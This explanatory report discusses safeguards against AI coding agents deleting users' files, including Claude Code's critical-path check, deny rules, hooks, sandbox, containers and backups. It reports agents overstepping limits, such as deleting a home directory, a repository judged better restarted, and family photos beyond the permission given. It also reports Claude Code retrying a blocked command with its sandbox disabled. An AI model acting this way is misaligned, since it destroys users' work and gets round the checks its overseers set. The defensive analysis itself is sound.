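Claude Code's next step depends on the permission mode. It asks the user in the ordinary mode, planning mode and the mode that accepts file edits automatically. In "don't ask" mode, which refuses anything that would need a prompt, it denies the command. In auto mode and bypass mode, it shows a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody responds. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If three of these prompts time out in one session, Claude Code immediately denies further removals of critical paths until the user sends a new message. Outside the terminal, auto mode denies the command without this prompt.

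The countdown protects people who leave the agent running and walk away. Someone at the keyboard can still approve the deletion, so the check depends partly on human judgment. But the prompt shows the warning "Dangerous rm operation on critical path", followed by the path, which is more helpful than seeing `~/` in an ordinary prompt.

Anthropic says the check can miss commands and doesn't replace an operating-system control. The check covers only rm and rmdir, but other programs can delete the same folders. Claude Code treats a missed command like any other, so in bypass mode it runs the command. The main list also leaves out ordinary folders inside the home directory. If a project is in ~/Documents/code, Documents is a critical path because it contains the working folder, but Pictures is not.

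Since version 2.1.311, users have also been able to turn off the prompt in bypass mode, using a variable whose name includes the words "even more dangerously". Anthropic says to do this only in an isolated environment that contains nothing the user needs to keep.

The check has not ended losses of this kind. In August 2026, Opus 5 removed a Windows user's profile directory with a plain `rm -rf`. It is unclear whether the check missed the path, someone approved the prompt, or the model was running in a different program.

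### When the check appeared

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) has no entry from October 2025 to March 2026 announcing the check. It is first mentioned in the entry for version 2.1.84, released on 26 March 2026, which "improved detection for dangerous removals" of Windows drive roots. The word "improved" implies that some form of the check already existed, but doesn't show how long it had been there. A change listed on 17 April extended the check to several macOS system folders for users with an allow rule for rm.

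Neither entry mentions bypass mode. By May, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* said that removing the root folder or home directory would trigger a prompt even in that mode, as "a circuit breaker against model error".

The changelog doesn't show whether the check existed on 8 December 2025. If the user was in bypass mode and saw no prompt, the check did not exist yet, did not apply in that mode, or failed. The timing also doesn't show that Anthropic added the check because of this incident, since it already had earlier reports to respond to, including Wolak's.

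### Deny rules and hooks

A deny rule for rm would stop the whole December command, including the deletion of the three project folders. Deny rules take precedence over allow rules and, according to the current documentation, also apply in bypass mode. Claude Code enforces them itself, whereas a written instruction to the model, such as a line in a project's CLAUDE.md file, only influences what Claude tries to do.

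Choosing the pattern for a deny rule is difficult. A rule against every `rm` command also blocks the clean-up the user asked for. To set a narrower rule, the user has to anticipate how the model will write the path, and Anthropic calls patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". A rule against `rm -rf ~/` would not match the same command written with the home directory's full path. Until April 2026, deny rules could also miss a command run through another program such as `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights.

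A hook is more flexible because it can run any test the user can program. In the Hacker News thread that tamnd started, postalcoder described a hook that blocks every `rm -rf`, and said others had replaced `rm` with a command that moves files to the Trash. In the December case, that command would probably have failed and left the home directory intact, because the Trash is inside the home directory and a folder can't be moved into itself.

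On 30 October 2025, Anthropic fixed a fault that had stopped hooks from running with the --dangerously-skip-permissions flag. Hooks could therefore have worked with that flag by the time of the incident, but only for users whose version included the fix.

A hook like postalcoder's would miss a deletion written in Python, but commenters disagreed about how much this matters. Sunaookami said language models use standard commands in practice, while nicolaslem said Claude Code routinely writes one-line programs.

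A simple hook would probably have stopped an accident like the one in December, because the model wrote an ordinary rm command and nothing suggests that it was trying to get around a restriction. The greater risk comes after a hook blocks the command, when the agent looks for another way to finish the clean-up and may include the same wrong folder.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic released the sandbox for Linux and Mac on 20 October 2025, seven weeks before the incident. It limits where shell commands and any programs they start can write. They can still write to the working folder and to any other folders the user adds. In May 2026 Anthropic was advising users to "enable the sandbox", so it was presumably off by default then. It is unclear whether it is on by default now.

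With the sandbox on, the December command would have left most of the home directory intact but would probably still have deleted files in the repository. The rm command works through a folder's contents one item at a time and carries on after an error. The operating system would have refused most of the deletions, but rm could still have deleted files in the repository when it got there. Any work the user had already pushed to a server would still exist there, but uncommitted changes would be gone.

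Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can still delete the working folder. An agent may do that on purpose; pcwelder wrote on Hacker News that Claude had once removed a repository because it had several problems and Claude thought it better to start again. A sandbox that lets an agent work on a project would also let it delete the project's files.

A bigger weakness is that, by default, Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode the retry needs no approval. In the thread that tamnd started, atombender asked, "Is it really sandboxing if the LLM itself can turn it off?" and described Claude Code attributing a failed build to the sandbox, then trying again with it disabled.

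The same thing could have happened in December. The rm command would have produced many permission errors, and a retry outside the sandbox would have deleted the rest of the home directory. Strict sandbox mode prevents such retries, and on 30 October 2025 Anthropic had added a setting to disable them. Today, the critical-path check should also catch the retry.

Until March 2026, Claude Code could run without its sandbox, and without a visible warning, if software the sandbox needed was missing. In April, Anthropic fixed another fault that had let commands run outside the sandbox without a permission prompt.

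Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, not the built-in tools for editing files. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a setting that blocks those tools from writing outside the working folders (Anthropic, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention shell commands, so the setting is best seen as an addition to the sandbox and would not have stopped rm.

### Containers, virtual machines and separate accounts

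A boundary around the whole agent is harder to escape by accident, because Claude Code has no option to turn it off. Hacker News commenters disagreed about which kind of boundary to use.

SoftTalker favoured the simplest option, a separate user account without administrator rights. In that account, `~/` would refer to the agent's own home directory, and ordinary file permissions would protect everyone else's files. Mjd objected that the agent could still read any file open to all users, and AnimalMuppet added that it could change or delete any file that all users can write to. SoftTalker replied that machines with hundreds of accounts work safely this way, and asked why anyone would leave an important file open to everyone. Mjd answered that the real question is whether one has done so by mistake, and "the answer is 'I don't know.'"

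I think SoftTalker is right that the December command would have missed the user's home directory. Mjd's objection is stronger for stolen passwords and keys. Oskarkk pointed out that you can also search for files with loose permissions. Mjd uses both a container and a separate account.

Running Claude Code under a separate account can be awkward on a Mac. Gwking set one up and used group permissions to control which work files Claude could see. This worked well, but getting Claude Code's login token into the second account's keychain was "an utter pain". When the token expired, gwking didn't have the patience to do it again.

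A container gives programs their own view of the file system, with only the folders that the user makes available, or mounts. It shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, while a virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. That extra separation helps contain hostile code, but it makes little difference to an accidental deletion, because in both cases what the agent can delete depends mainly on what the user has mounted. Doubled112 could imagine the same loss in either through "an overlooked mount".

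Docker used the incident to advertise a product that runs the agent in a small virtual machine. Docker's article gives an example in which the December command wipes the workspace but leaves the user's real home directory untouched. The example is only written out, with the results in brackets, so it isn't evidence from a test. But the reasoning is sound, because a command run inside the virtual machine can't delete a folder that doesn't exist there.

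Docker is less convincing when it says the user can throw the sandbox away and start again. It describes the workspace as a mount of the project folder, which suggests that the command would delete the user's own project files. A new sandbox wouldn't restore work that existed only in that folder. To reduce this loss, Docker lets users mount folders as read-only or have the agent work in a separate Git worktree, a second working copy of the project on its own branch.

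Isolation also takes effort. Stevefan1999 found it tedious to host container-based development environments. hurturue wrote a script that creates a new virtual machine for each Claude session and mounts a few host folders as read-only.

Isolating files also does not limit what the agent can do elsewhere. Stevefan1999 gave the example of an agent deleting a database it has permission to use. Spott, who runs Claude in virtual machines that hold only the relevant repository, worried most about leaked data and a forced push, which can overwrite a project's history on a remote server. Three of the machines hold the same repository, so spott expects to be able to restore it from one of the others.

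### Backups

A backup helps whichever safeguard failed. Xmddmx pointed out on Hacker News that Time Machine, the Mac's backup program, makes hourly backups by default once it is running. Backups on an external drive would normally have survived the December command, because macOS places external drives outside the home directory. The user would then have lost only what had changed since the last backup.

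A different command could reach the backup too. Doubled112 had heard of people deleting their backups along with their files because a network storage drive was mounted at the time. This is hearsay, but it is plausible, because rm can delete files on a mounted drive just as it can in any other folder. The current critical-path check covers recursive deletions on external drives, but it has the same gaps there as elsewhere. A backup is safer if the agent's account has no permission to change it or if the drive is disconnected between backups.

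Stevefan1999 suggested taking a snapshot of the file system each time the user approves a command that changes something. Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take snapshots quickly. Stevefan1999 noted that the agent must not be able to delete the snapshots or overwrite the disk that holds them.

Cloud storage can help too, but if it copies deletions from the computer, it helps only for a limited time. Docker describes how Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, to organise his wife's desktop in early 2026. Davidov had given it permission to delete temporary Office files, but it removed a folder containing 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files. The deletion bypassed the Trash, and Davidov got the photos back only because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days and that period had not yet ended.
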